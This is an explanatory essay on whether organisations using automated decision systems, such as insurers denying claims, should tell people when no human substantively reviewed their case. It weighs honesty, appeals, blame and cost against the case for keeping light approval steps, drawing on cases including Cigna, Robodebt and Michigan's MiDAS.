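# Should AI deployers disclose when a decision received no substantive human review?

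## What counts as a decision without substantive human review

Many organisations let software decide matters that affect people, such as whether an insurer pays a claim or a website removes a post, and then have an employee approve the result. The approval is often very quick, which raises the question of whether it helps the people affected or whether they would be better off being told that nobody looked at their case.

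In a fictitious example that later sections reuse, an insurer's software issues 10,000 denials, 200 of them for claims the insurer should have paid. An employee approves each denial within seconds, and all the letters go out, including the 200 wrong ones. The error rate of 2 per cent covers only denials, not claims the software paid by mistake.

Real insurers have worked much like this. Over two months in 2022, doctors at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, denied more than 300,000 requests for payment and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents examined by reporters at ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Former employees told the reporters that a program flagged claims in which the test did not match Cigna's list of acceptable tests for the diagnosis, and that doctors signed off the denials in batches without opening the patients'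 files. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. A class action over the system is unresolved. In August 2026 the two sides were still arranging depositions, and under their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) the argument over class certification would run until March 2027. The health policy organisation KFF, in *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), describes a similar case, in which the US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of denying claims in bulk with no individual evaluation. That case ended in a settlement that included a fund for the people affected.

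In one of the letters, Cigna told Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, that it would not pay for a $350 blood test. One of its medical directors had signed the letter. Most people would take such a signature to mean that a doctor had considered the case, so an insurer can imply that a review took place without saying so.

### The terms

The insurer is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses an AI system to make or shape decisions, as distinct from the company that built it. The distinction matters in disputes over blame. In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often badly placed to spot the risks. But the deployer controls human review, since it sets the employee's workload and can log how long each file stayed open.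 The *recipient* is the person a decision is about or addressed to, here the policyholder.

In a *substantive review*, a person with the time, information, competence and authority to change the outcome examines the case before the decision takes effect. A human sign-off that fails any of these conditions is a *nominal approval*, or rubber stamp. Even if the insurer's employee knows the policy terms and has authority to reverse a denial, a few seconds is too short to use that knowledge or authority. A doctor who has enough time but no access to the patient's file can't give a substantive review either. California and Colorado have written comparable tests into rules that start on 1 January 2027. Neither state sets a minimum review time, according to summaries by Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

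An *unreviewed decision* is one that took effect without substantive review, whether or not someone clicked "approve". All 10,000 denials in the example are unreviewed, including the 9,800 correct ones. A nominal approval may still stop some errors, but we would have to measure how many.

The definition requires review before the decision takes effect, so an appeal can correct an unreviewed decision but can't make it a reviewed one. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. An outside reviewer then went through his medical record and found the test justified, seven months after the blood was drawn. The original denial still counts as unreviewed because it took effect before anyone had opened the file.

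The software does not have to be sophisticated either. Cigna's program was more than a decade old and worked from a list. The accounting firm Raymond Chabot Grant Thornton points out in *Law 25* that Quebec's privacy law likewise does not distinguish between systems that learn and systems that follow fixed rules. The law also covers a program that discards job applications from people with too few years of experience.

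### Where the person stands

Suppose the insurer's employee falls ill and nobody fills in. If the employee has to approve each denial before it takes effect, the denial letters stop. If the employee monitors the system and can intervene, the letters still go out, with nobody to stop one. Some insurers might only check a sample of letters after posting them, say 100 of the 10,000, in which case the illness delays the check but doesn't affect the letters. If no human is involved in the process, a staff absence changes nothing.

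*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) bases its account of human involvement on this sort of counterfactual. A person is "in the loop" if the process cannot produce any decision without their contribution, and "on the loop" if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, modify or override them. The scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 has a level at which the computer acts if the human approves, and directly above it a level at which the human has a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux object that the scale treats the move between these levels as one more increment, although it changes the kind of causal role the human has. The insurer might need only a few lines of code to make this change, by removing the "approve" button and sending each denial after an hour unless someone objects. None of the 10,000 denials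 would then depend on a click, as all of them did before.

Checking a sample afterwards also puts a person on the loop in this scheme, but the correction affects only later decisions. A random 100 of the 10,000 letters would contain two wrong denials on average. Finding them may lead the insurer to fix its software, but doesn't by itself help the other 198 policyholders who were wrongly denied. If the insurer instead held all the letters overnight and released them after a check, Baum and Laux would class the check with live monitoring despite the delay, because it could still change any letter before it took effect.

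People set the rules even for a process that runs without human involvement. In 2014 Cigna officials considered adding a test for nerve damage to the program's list. They estimated that Cigna would then turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it would previously have paid, and save roughly $2.4 million, and they added the test. Baum and Laux call this kind of control "anticipatory", provided that the people who set the rules can inspect the results and revise them. Adding the test was a deliberate human decision about a class of claims, but it did not involve examining any of the individual claims that would be turned down.

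A person's causal position in a decision is also a poor guide to how carefully they review it. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine", but rubber-stamping does not, in their view, make someone an overseer. They argue that this distinction matters legally. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", and on its wording a perfunctory click might be enough to take a decision outside it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, which a well-prepared monitor could provide without handling most cases. A well-prepared person acting as a switch may therefore protect people better than one who rubber-stamps decisions as a gate.

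Monitoring an automated system does seem to protect people, but it does not mean that each decision was reviewed. An employee who watches a dashboard and never opens a given policyholder's file has not examined that policyholder's claim, however closely they watch. Baum and Laux give vigilant inaction some credit because the monitor would have stopped a defective output, but that credit belongs more to the system as a whole than to the single case. A recipient might reasonably want to know whether the system was monitored and whether anyone reviewed their own case.

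### What the insurer could tell the recipient

Whatever its arrangement, the insurer could print one of these sentences in its letters:

- "We used AI in assessing your claim."
- "No person reviewed your claim before we denied it."
- "An employee approved this denial after four seconds, without opening your file."

The sentence about AI would also be true of a claim that a doctor had spent an hour reviewing with some help from software. It would also appear nearly everywhere. KFF cites a survey of 93 American insurers in which 84 per cent used AI or machine learning for at least one task. To print the sentence about the missing reviewer, the insurer has to decide where nominal approval ends and substantive review begins. Reporting the four seconds avoids that decision but requires records of what the employee did. A *review label* is a statement that tells the recipient whether and how a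 human reviewed the decision, so the sentence about AI is not one.

Companies can also say that a decision system has a "human in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, use the title term for systems where this human has no evident effect on the decision. They trace the loop metaphor to machinery with real control loops, such as remotely supervised robots, and argue that in decision systems it hides what people do. The phrase would be accurate on all 10,000 of the insurer's letters by Baum and Laux's definition, but it would mislead most readers.

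Most AI disclosure rules concern only whether AI was used. From January 2027, insurers in Utah must tell enrollees when they use AI to review coverage requests, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*. Colorado's new law on automated decisions, Senate Bill 26-189, requires deployers to give notice that they used or will use such technology. After a denial, the deployer must also explain what role the system played, Zweifel-Keegan reports. The recipient can perhaps guess the human's role from that explanation.

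A few rules come closer to disclosing review itself. California's notice must describe what the human does, but people receive it before any decision is made. In Australia, privacy policies must list the kinds of decisions that software makes alone and, separately, the kinds to which it contributes substantially and directly, as the law firm Allens explains in *Automated decision making transparency* (2026). The privacy regulator's *APP Guidelines* (OAIC, 2025) give 10 December 2026 as the start date. A policyholder could learn from these lists that the insurer automates some denials, but not whether it automated theirs. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026), a survey of American legislation, describes bills that only require companies to report whether, and to what extent, a human reviewer takes part. Khan ranks these bills among the weak ones because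 they do not require the review. But if the report went to the recipient of the decision, it would be a review label.

Online platforms in the European Union already report whether their content moderation decisions were automated. A platform that removes or restricts a user's content has to send the user a statement of reasons, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and online platforms also file these statements in a public database. The Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* received 3.8 billion statements over 180 days in 2026, and 43 per cent of the decisions, or about 1.6 billion, were fully automated. An earlier analysis of 439 million statements from eight very large platforms, *Trading nuance for scale*, found that the platforms enforced the vast majority automatically. The entries classify decisions as automated, partially automated or manual, and an independent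 dashboard, *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly*, sorts them under the same three headings. But "partially automated" could cover both a moderator who read the post carefully and one who only pressed a key, so the categories show whether a person was involved but not whether the review was substantive.

Some legislators have taken the opposite approach and required or proposed disclosure that a person did take part. In Washington State, an insurer that denies a request must disclose the credentials of the clinician who exercised oversight, according to the National Law Review. A Florida bill would have required property insurers to name the person who decided to deny a claim and state that AI was not the sole basis for the denial, as Insurance Journal reported in *Florida House Panel Passes Bill Requiring Human Touch on Claims Denials* (2025). The bill passed the House in March 2026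 and died in a Senate committee eight days later, according to FastDemocracy's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*. An insurer might well consider a nominal approval enough to justify such a statement.

Notice is only one of the forms the law has taken. From January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) bars health insurers from denying coverage as medically unnecessary on an AI system's output alone. A qualified professional must review and approve the denial. Colorado's separate law on automated decisions gives people a right to review on request after an adverse outcome, according to the legislature's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. In Quebec, an organisation that relies exclusively on automated processing must tell people so by the time it makes the decision (Fasken quotes the provision in *Algorithmic scoring and the CJEU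 decision on SHUFA* (2024)). The duty does not apply if a person intervenes significantly. Some American bills, like some rules for AI-generated text, require no label after human review of any kind, and Khan warns that even a cursory look can then serve as an "escape clause".

### Four answers

The insurer could tell each recipient of its 10,000 letters that nobody reviewed the decision, and stop presenting the click as a review. Defenders of the light approval step would keep the employee clicking, because even a hurried person may catch some errors and someone should be accountable for a denial. Others would require substantive review for decisions this serious and accept the extra staff hours. A fourth option is to publish error rates, on the view that a policyholder learns more from the 2 per cent figure than from knowing who looked at the decision.

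An insurer could adopt more than one of these, and could publish the error rate alongside any of the others. The choice between labelling the letters and keeping the click is harder, and depends a good deal on how many of the 200 errors a few seconds of attention would prevent and on what policyholders do once they learn that nobody looked.

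## The case for saying that nobody reviewed the decision

An insurer that accepted the case for disclosure would print "No person reviewed your claim before we denied it" on all 10,000 letters and remove the employee's signature. Supporters of disclosure hold that people are better off knowing that a decision was automated than falsely believing that a person made it, even though disclosure would not make any denial more accurate. They can make five arguments, each with a moral premise and a factual one.

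| Argument | Moral premise | Factual premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | A deployer should not give recipients a false impression of how it decided their case. | Recipients take a sign-off to mean that somebody examined the case. | The insurer should stop presenting the click as a review. |
| Appeals | People should have the information they need to decide whether to contest a decision. | Knowing that nobody looked would help them decide. | The insurer should tell every recipient. |
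| Blame | Blame should fall on those who control the outcome. | A sign-off draws blame to an employee who controls very little. | The insurer should not put the employee's name to denials the employee never examined. |
| Legitimacy | Nobody should accept a flawed system on the strength of a safeguard that does not work. | Claims of human oversight lead regulators and the public to do so. | The insurer should stop citing the approvals as a safeguard. |
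| Money | A deployer should spend its safeguards budget where it protects people most. | Appeals and audits would protect people better than the clicks do, for the same money. | The insurer should drop the approval step and fund appeals and audits. |

Few people would reject the moral premises outright, so most of the dispute is about the facts. The arguments also require different things of an insurer. It could satisfy the honesty argument by sending unsigned letters that don't mention a human. Only the argument about appeals requires it to tell every recipient that nobody reviewed the decision, and only the argument about money requires it to stop having staff click through decisions without reviewing them.

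### A false impression

Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, ask whether it matters that a human appears to control a decision, apart from whether one really does. They call the false appearance "skeuomorphic humanity", after design features kept only as ornament, such as the shutter sound on a phone camera. A real person can create this appearance. In their example, a clerk at a motor vehicle office turns away a driver whose insurance card is digital rather than paper. They write that the human "acts as a bait-and-switch", because the driver pleads with a clerk who seems able to make an exception but has no power to do so.

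A doctor's signature under a judgement about medical necessity, like the medical director's on Nick van Terheyden's denial from Cigna, invites the recipient to think that the doctor reviewed the case. An insurer might answer that the signature only shows who authorised the letter, like a bank chief executive's name under a notice about interest rates, but that notice isn't a judgement about an individual customer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that people affected by a supervised system may wrongly assume that its operators will catch any anomaly. That seems plausible, although it would take a survey to find out how many recipients take a signature as a sign of review.

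Brennan-Marquez and his co-authors are an awkward source for the moral premise unless they are quoted in context. They write that "liberal subjects are entitled to know how the world they occupy actually works", but they are discussing the reverse case, in which a company hides human workers behind an apparently automatic service. They also accept some false appearances, such as a care robot that seems human and so may comfort an elderly patient. That exception is hard to extend to a denial letter, where the false impression mainly benefits the insurer.

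### Humanwashing and the law

Wilson and colleagues model the word "humanwashing" on greenwashing. They use it for language and labels that show a system in the best possible light and leave out uncomfortable facts about its downsides. They advise anyone who meets the phrase "human in the loop" to ask what effect the person has on the decisions and whether there is evidence of it. The insurer could not answer either question with a count of approvals.

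They also identify a legal reason to use the phrase "human in the loop". The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, so a company could have gained by using the phrase without specifying what the human did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The GDPR's protections for decisions "based solely on automated processing" remain, but Wilson and colleagues expect them not to cover most AI deployments.

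European data protection authorities tried to close this gap in 2018. Their guidance, which Brennan-Marquez and colleagues quote, requires oversight to be more than "a token gesture" and the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision. On that reading, the GDPR's protections still cover a denial that someone approved with a four-second click. But somebody first has to discover that the click took four seconds, and a policyholder can't tell that from the letter. An insurer in Europe that printed "No person reviewed your claim" would be conceding that its oversight fell short of this standard. That makes the label valuable to recipients, but it is also a reason to doubt that many deployers would adopt it voluntarily.

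### Whether to appeal

Most research on human oversight concerns the operator, such as the doctor or caseworker who uses the system. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that the central question should include whether the person being judged has room to understand, question and reshape the decision. A policyholder who believes that a doctor has weighed their case may well defer to the doctor. If they know that nobody has, they know that an appeal could get them a first human examination rather than a second opinion. The same holds for users of online platforms in the European Union, where the law requires qualified staff to be involved only once a user complains about the initial decision (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

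Policyholders can't tell from the label whether their own denial is wrong, though, because the same sentence appears on all 10,000 letters. If the label raised the share of people who appeal from 10 to 20 per cent, equally among those rightly and wrongly denied, the insurer would receive 1,000 more appeals, 20 of them from people it should have paid. Another 160 wrongly denied policyholders would still not appeal. These figures are invented, and people with good claims may be more likely to appeal than the rest, but they show how much the argument depends on how people respond to the label.

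Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes the related complaint that any right to human review after the fact puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed. Many of them lack the means or the knowledge to use the right. Labeling decisions that nobody reviewed would give them some of that knowledge, but not the means.

### Who takes the blame

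If a newspaper reported on one of the 200 wrong denials, the insurer could point to the employee who approved it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Such a person takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the technology.

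In the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the relevant water level, and managers had put up with clogging filters for weeks. Within a fortnight, the front page of the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. Green describes a more recent case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false match by facial recognition software. The police chief, who had admitted that the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and commanding officer faced discipline. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes the same pattern in the case of a nurse who takes the blame for not catching a medical chatbot's dangerous recommendation.

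Elish limits her claim to public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, and she expects crumple zones to form mostly after highly publicised accidents. Even then, they do not always form. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, press reports blamed the computer, and the technicians had no way of knowing that it had malfunctioned. In the Cigna case, too, the class action is against the company, not the doctors who signed.

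Experiments on blame have produced mixed results. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) reports that people shifted responsibility for an error from the AI to its human teammate, even when they were the teammate. But the humans in those experiments shared responsibility with the AI, so they had more of it than the insurer's employee has in practice. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) recounts an earlier study in which participants read about moral violations based on publicised AI failures. They attributed more wrongness to the AI, but not to the organisation, programmers or users behind it.

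That last result should worry supporters of the label. The sentence "No person reviewed your claim" might spare the employee blame but leave readers blaming the software, when managers chose the software and set the workload. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls for organisations to name someone who is responsible for a deployed system from end to end. The insurer could print that person's name in place of the employee's.

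### Cover for flawed systems

The argument from legitimacy concerns people who never receive a letter, such as legislators, judges and regulators. Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, most of them proposed or enacted laws. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some call for "meaningful" oversight. He argues that research gives little reason to think people can perform the oversight that any of these policies require. He concludes that the policies provide "a false sense of security" and lead agencies to adopt algorithms that they might otherwise have had to fix or abandon.

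One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried that the program might be biased or inaccurate, but allowed judges to consult its scores because they could always override them. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useful only if it is allowed to affect sentences, in which case it needs to be accurate, whatever discretion the judge has. He finds a similar double standard at Austria's public employment service, which praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, then described it as a mere "second opinion" when critics raised its limitations.

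Green's evidence that oversight reassures people comes from rulings, policies and official statements. It shows that institutions use human oversight to defend their systems, but not that they would have dropped those systems without it. Still, outsiders can easily mistake an empty review for a working one. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes overloaded institutions that keep approving cases at the usual rate, so they appear to function while undetected errors harm people outside. Kasneci and Kasneci add that when reviewers approve nearly everything unchanged, the model may be very good or the review may be ceremonial. A regulator who sees only the insurer's 10,000 approvals cannot tell which is true.

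Green wants an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and to obtain public approval. He does not conclude that governments should remove the human and disclose that they have done so. A label disclosing the lack of review would remove the false reassurance of human oversight, but it would not impose any of these requirements.

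### What the clicks cost

Green comes close to the argument about money when he proposes moving effort from checking single decisions to examining the system, though he does not frame it as a budget question. However, ending cursory reviews would free little time. At four seconds each, the employee's 10,000 approvals take about 11 hours. If a substantive review takes half an hour, that time would allow 22 reviews, and 22 denials picked at random would contain, on average, less than one of the 200 errors. Cigna's doctors, at 1.2 seconds a request, spent only about 100 hours on 300,000 denials.

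The savings grow if each approval takes longer. At five minutes each, the approvals would take 833 hours, enough time for nearly 1,700 half-hour reviews, which would find about 33 errors in a random sample and perhaps more among people who appeal. But someone who spends five minutes on a file may already be catching errors, which the insurer would miss if it ended the approvals. The more cursory the approvals are, the less money the insurer saves by ending them. The argument is therefore strongest for reviews that take substantial time but achieve little, and measured rates of error detection are needed to show whether many such reviews exist. Counting costs beyond the time spent on approvals, such as the salaries of doctors whom an insurer employs mainly to sign, could also strengthen the argument somewhat.

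### Would a label speed the removal of people?

A label might make unreviewed decisions respectable. As long as the insurer keeps an employee on the approval step, it concedes that a person should take part in a denial, and a regulator can press it to give that employee more time. Once its letters routinely end with "No person reviewed your claim", the insurer can dismiss the employee and call itself transparent.

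The change would also be hard to reverse. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues note that putting a human back is often costly and against the interests of whoever automated the process. Reviewers' skills also fade. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, but they conclude that deployers should support reviewers with training, rotation and better interfaces. From 2014 to 2019, job advisers in Poland had formal authority to override an algorithm that sorted the unemployed into categories, but heavy workloads, poor training and unclear guidelines often kept them from doing so, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). An employment service could have given those advisers more time, but labeling the decisions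 as unreviewed would have been cheaper.

Supporters of the label can reply that nominal approval itself helps remove people from decisions. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues note that the appearance of a human can ease a system's move to full automation, and that while the appearance lasts, the public can't properly debate whether it wants such decisions automated. The insurer's employee has already stopped reviewing claims, and the click hides this. With the sentence on every letter, patients and legislators could at least see how many denials nobody reviews. The sentence also would not make those denials lawful. Under Colorado's rules for 2027, a health insurer that printed it on a denial of medical necessity would be admitting a violation.

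This reply works well where the law separately requires a real review for certain decisions. Where the label is the only rule, the only consequence of an unreviewed denial for the insurer is some embarrassment, which is likely to fade once every competitor prints the same line. The reply also depends on the employee having caught almost no errors. If a few seconds of attention stopped even 20 wrong denials for every 200 that went out, dismissing the employee would leave those 20 people without money they were owed, even though their letters would be honest about the lack of review.

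## The case for keeping a light human approval step

The insurer could also keep having its employee approve all 10,000 denials, at about four seconds each. Most supporters of quick approvals would reject the word "nominal", and few defend a four-second click in itself.

Cigna comes closest to making this case. Cigna (2023) described the process behind its doctors' rapid denials as a simple way to speed up payments to clinicians for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. A spokesperson told Healthcare Finance News that Cigna automatically pays the vast majority of claims that go through the process, and that those it declines make up less than 1 per cent of all its claims. The review also happens after treatment, and most patients pay nothing extra even if Cigna declines the claim, according to a company statement in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing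 it of improperly rejecting claims*. This defends quick processing when the sums are small, but it does not explain what the doctor's signature adds. The plaintiffs say that the law requires a physician to review each case individually and that the process evades this requirement.

Engineers defend a more selective approval step. Many software agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, stop to ask their users for approval. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) supports such requests when an action is high-stakes or irreversible, or when the agent needs to know what the user wants. It advises letting routine work run without them, partly because people review badly when requests come too often. An insurer that followed this advice might send its employee only the 300 largest or strangest denials. The employee could then spend more than two minutes on each in the 11 hours now spent clicking.

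### Gross errors

A few seconds may be too short to weigh medical evidence but long enough to notice something absurd. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) explains that this can work for a tool with a narrow job because the person only has to check whether the answer makes sense given what they know about the wider situation, not how the tool reached it. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues mention a model that classed pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk because such patients had historically received much better care and so had done better than others. A doctor could see that something was wrong without knowing anything about the model. If a faulty update made the insurer's software deny every claim for childbirth, the employee would probably notice within a few hours.

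The same paper argues that this kind of check fails for general-purpose AI, which takes over the analysis itself. The reviewer would have to redo the analysis to know whether it was sound, which would use up the time the software was supposed to save.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which builds on Baum and Laux, argues that an approval step completed as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all". That seems too strong if the employee would stop the childbirth denials, but the employee can only notice an error if something on the screen reveals it. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing off 50 denials took about ten seconds, which leaves very little chance to notice an error.

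Michigan offers a rare comparison between decisions with and without human involvement. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. The agency later reviewed 62,784 unappealed fraud findings. MiDAS had made 40,195 of these without human involvement, and the agency reversed 85 per cent of them, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). An investigator had handled the other 22,589, and the agency reversed 44 per cent of those. Human involvement may well have prevented many false accusations. However, the agency did not assign cases at random, so the investigators may have received stronger ones, and they presumably gave them more than a brief look.

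The 44 per cent is also alarming in itself, and much of it had a single cause. About halfway through its review of the cases that involved staff, the agency had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 findings. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72 per cent of those reversals, or about a third of all the staff-handled findings reviewed by then, to the way the agency had averaged wages. It had spread a person's pay evenly over a whole quarter, so someone who worked in January, lost their job and claimed benefits in March would appear to have been working while claiming. Staff who apply a bad rule will not catch the errors it produces, and looking longer at each case may not help them much.

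Software could catch some gross errors too. An alert for a sudden jump in denials of one procedure would catch the childbirth claims, perhaps sooner than the employee would. But someone has to think of the alert beforehand, whereas a person can notice a problem nobody anticipated. Of the benefits defenders claim for the approval step, this one depends most on a person looking at individual cases.

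### A name on the decision

If a denial turns out to be wrong, a manager or a court can question the person who signed it. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, explains that laws requiring a human overseer are meant to ensure that someone is there to intervene when a machine errs and to bear the responsibility, which gives that person a reason to take precautions. But it criticizes these laws for requiring the person's presence without ensuring that they are able to oversee anything.

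Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, identify nine purposes a human in the loop might serve, including accountability. They accept that the person may legitimately bear responsibility if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. The insurer's employee perhaps has the power but not the time. The paper also describes the collision of the USS John S. McCain, a US Navy destroyer with a confusing touchscreen steering system. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system for its other destroyers. Blaming the captain did little to make the people who chose the system more careful.

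A better argument for the signature is that it leaves evidence. Reporters could work out how little time Cigna's doctors spent on each denial because the doctors had to sign the denials and the company kept records. Lawyers can also question doctors under oath about what they read before signing. If the software had issued the denials alone, the letters would not have implied more review than the doctors did, but the public might also have learned much less about the process.

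Still, none of this requires someone to approve each case. A commentary in FedScoop, a news site about government technology, argues that someone must have the power to suspend a system, require additional review and accept responsibility when things go wrong. An insurer could give that job to a senior manager, whose name would replace the employee's on the letters. The insurer would also need to log what the software did, to replace the evidence the signatures provided.

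### Slowing a faulty system

People are slow, which Crootof and colleagues count as a possible benefit. For instance, regulators could curb high-frequency trading by requiring a person to approve each trade.

Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme, is the clearest example of the harm that speed can do. It compared the incomes welfare recipients had reported with averages from their tax records, then demanded repayment of supposed debts. Officers had manually reviewed about 20,000 files a year before the scheme, according to the royal commission's report, reproduced by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023). By Christmas 2016 the government was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. The scheme wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reports that the royal commissioner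 called the decision to remove human intervention a key factor.

The officers whom Robodebt displaced checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required employers to provide more specific pay records. These steps took time, which limited the number of debts the government could raise, and would have exposed many of the errors that income averaging produced. A quick approval, by contrast, neither limits the number of decisions nor exposes errors. One Cigna doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month, according to HealthLeaders.

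If a faulty update introduced errors into the insurer's 10,000 denials, its employee would still approve them all within two working days. Software limited to 500 letters a day would take 20 working days to send them. By then, complaints should have reached the insurer, and someone could switch the system off. The rate limit therefore contains the damage far better than the employee's click, and it requires someone to read complaints but not to review individual cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns software security, similarly recommends preset limits instead of an approval queue for any action that allows less time than a competent reviewer would need.

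### Keeping people who can review

Defenders can also argue that even a poor approval step keeps on staff some people who could later review claims properly. Governments can rehire, but Michigan and Australia did so after the harm. Michigan laid off many of its staff when it introduced MiDAS, and the system then ran for nearly two years without intervention, according to the Wisconsin Law Review. The agency later returned every fraud determination to trained staff. In Australia, InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023) reports that, after Robodebt, the minister responsible for government services said the government had created thousands of permanent posts to put "the 'human' back into human services".

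Experience also seems to help people catch errors. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a study of child welfare services that used a program to score the risk in incoming cases. Letting staff consider other information and override the score led to better results. This was more feasible where staff had training and experience in deciding without the program.

That finding is also a problem for the defenders, because clicking "approve" isn't practice at deciding. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* requires that a reviewer can perform the task unaided, and recommends scheduled practice without the machine and regular tests with planted errors. The insurer could have its medical staff decide 200 claims a month before they see the software's answer. They would keep their skills, and the insurer would learn how often its software is wrong. Clicking through 10,000 denials keeps the staff employed,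 which is useful if the insurer later gives them real reviews to do, but it probably does little for their judgement.

Some people support human involvement partly because it protects jobs. Crootof and colleagues call protecting jobs the "warm body" role, and they find it entirely predictable that the American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", which emphasises that AI assists doctors. Doctors may still be right that sign-off is valuable, but their support is weak evidence that it is.

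### When reviewers nearly always agree

The insurer's software is right about 98 per cent of its denials, so even a perfect reviewer would uphold nearly all of them. Business groups have made this argument in Colorado, where the attorney general's department is writing rules for the state's law on automated decisions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Pre-Rulemaking Informal Input* (2026) asks the state to consider whether a reviewer has the practical ability and authority to override the software, "not whether they routinely do so". Crenshaw's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (2026), submitted on the Chamber's behalf, adds that a reviewer who agrees with the software may still have carried out a meaningful review.

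This is correct, but it protects careful reviewers, not the insurer's employee. The Chamber's factors for meaningful review include access to the relevant information and "documented consideration of the consumer's specific circumstances", which nobody can manage in four seconds. NetChoice, a technology trade association, similarly wants a reviewer to evaluate the decision and its primary evidence, without having to audit the software's technical output. It warns that too much mandatory human involvement could bring back the inconsistency that good software reduces. Both groups are defending a review that might be less thorough than regulators would like but that still requires more than clicking a button.

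Crenshaw asks Colorado to drop its proposed requirement to document the evidence each reviewer considered and their written reasons, since companies might face litigation over these records. Without them, an outsider would struggle to tell whether a reviewer agreed after reading the file or out of habit. A complete absence of overrides is stronger evidence that review is not happening. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing, "whatever the process document says".

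The Chamber also makes an argument about incentives. Colorado's draft rules would presume that software influenced a decision if the reviewer saw its output and decided the same way, unless the company shows otherwise. In a further comment that October, Crenshaw (2026) objected that this "penalizes accuracy" and removes a reason to have people review decisions at all. The same objection could apply to a review label. If the insurer must print "No person reviewed your claim" whether or not its employee clicks to approve, it has less reason to pay the employee. But the case for keeping the approval step gives no reason to hide how short it was. The sentence that reports a four-second approval would avoid the incentive problem, because the insurer could improve it by allowing more time.

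### Whether anyone builds the substitutes

Most of the benefits, then, do not require a person to approve each case. A rate limit slows a faulty system, a kill switch stops it, a named manager answers for it, and regular practice without the system preserves expertise. To catch gross errors, the software company SAS's *The need for AI safeguards with human in the loop systems* (2025) suggests asking for human review only when a case crosses some threshold, or pausing randomly selected cases for a quality check. But these arrangements have gaps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that oversight of aggregate performance scales well but "sees individual harm late", and recommends adding individual approval for decisions above a certain value or affecting vulnerable people.

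The defenders' best reply is that organisations rarely build these safeguards. An insurer that drops the approval step to save money has little reason to spend the savings on audits, and it may never build the kill switch. Robodebt fits this account. The University of Technology Sydney's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* says that the scheme continued because internal and external accountability both failed and oversight mechanisms were absent. Similarly, MiDAS issued fraud findings for almost two years before the agency stopped it.

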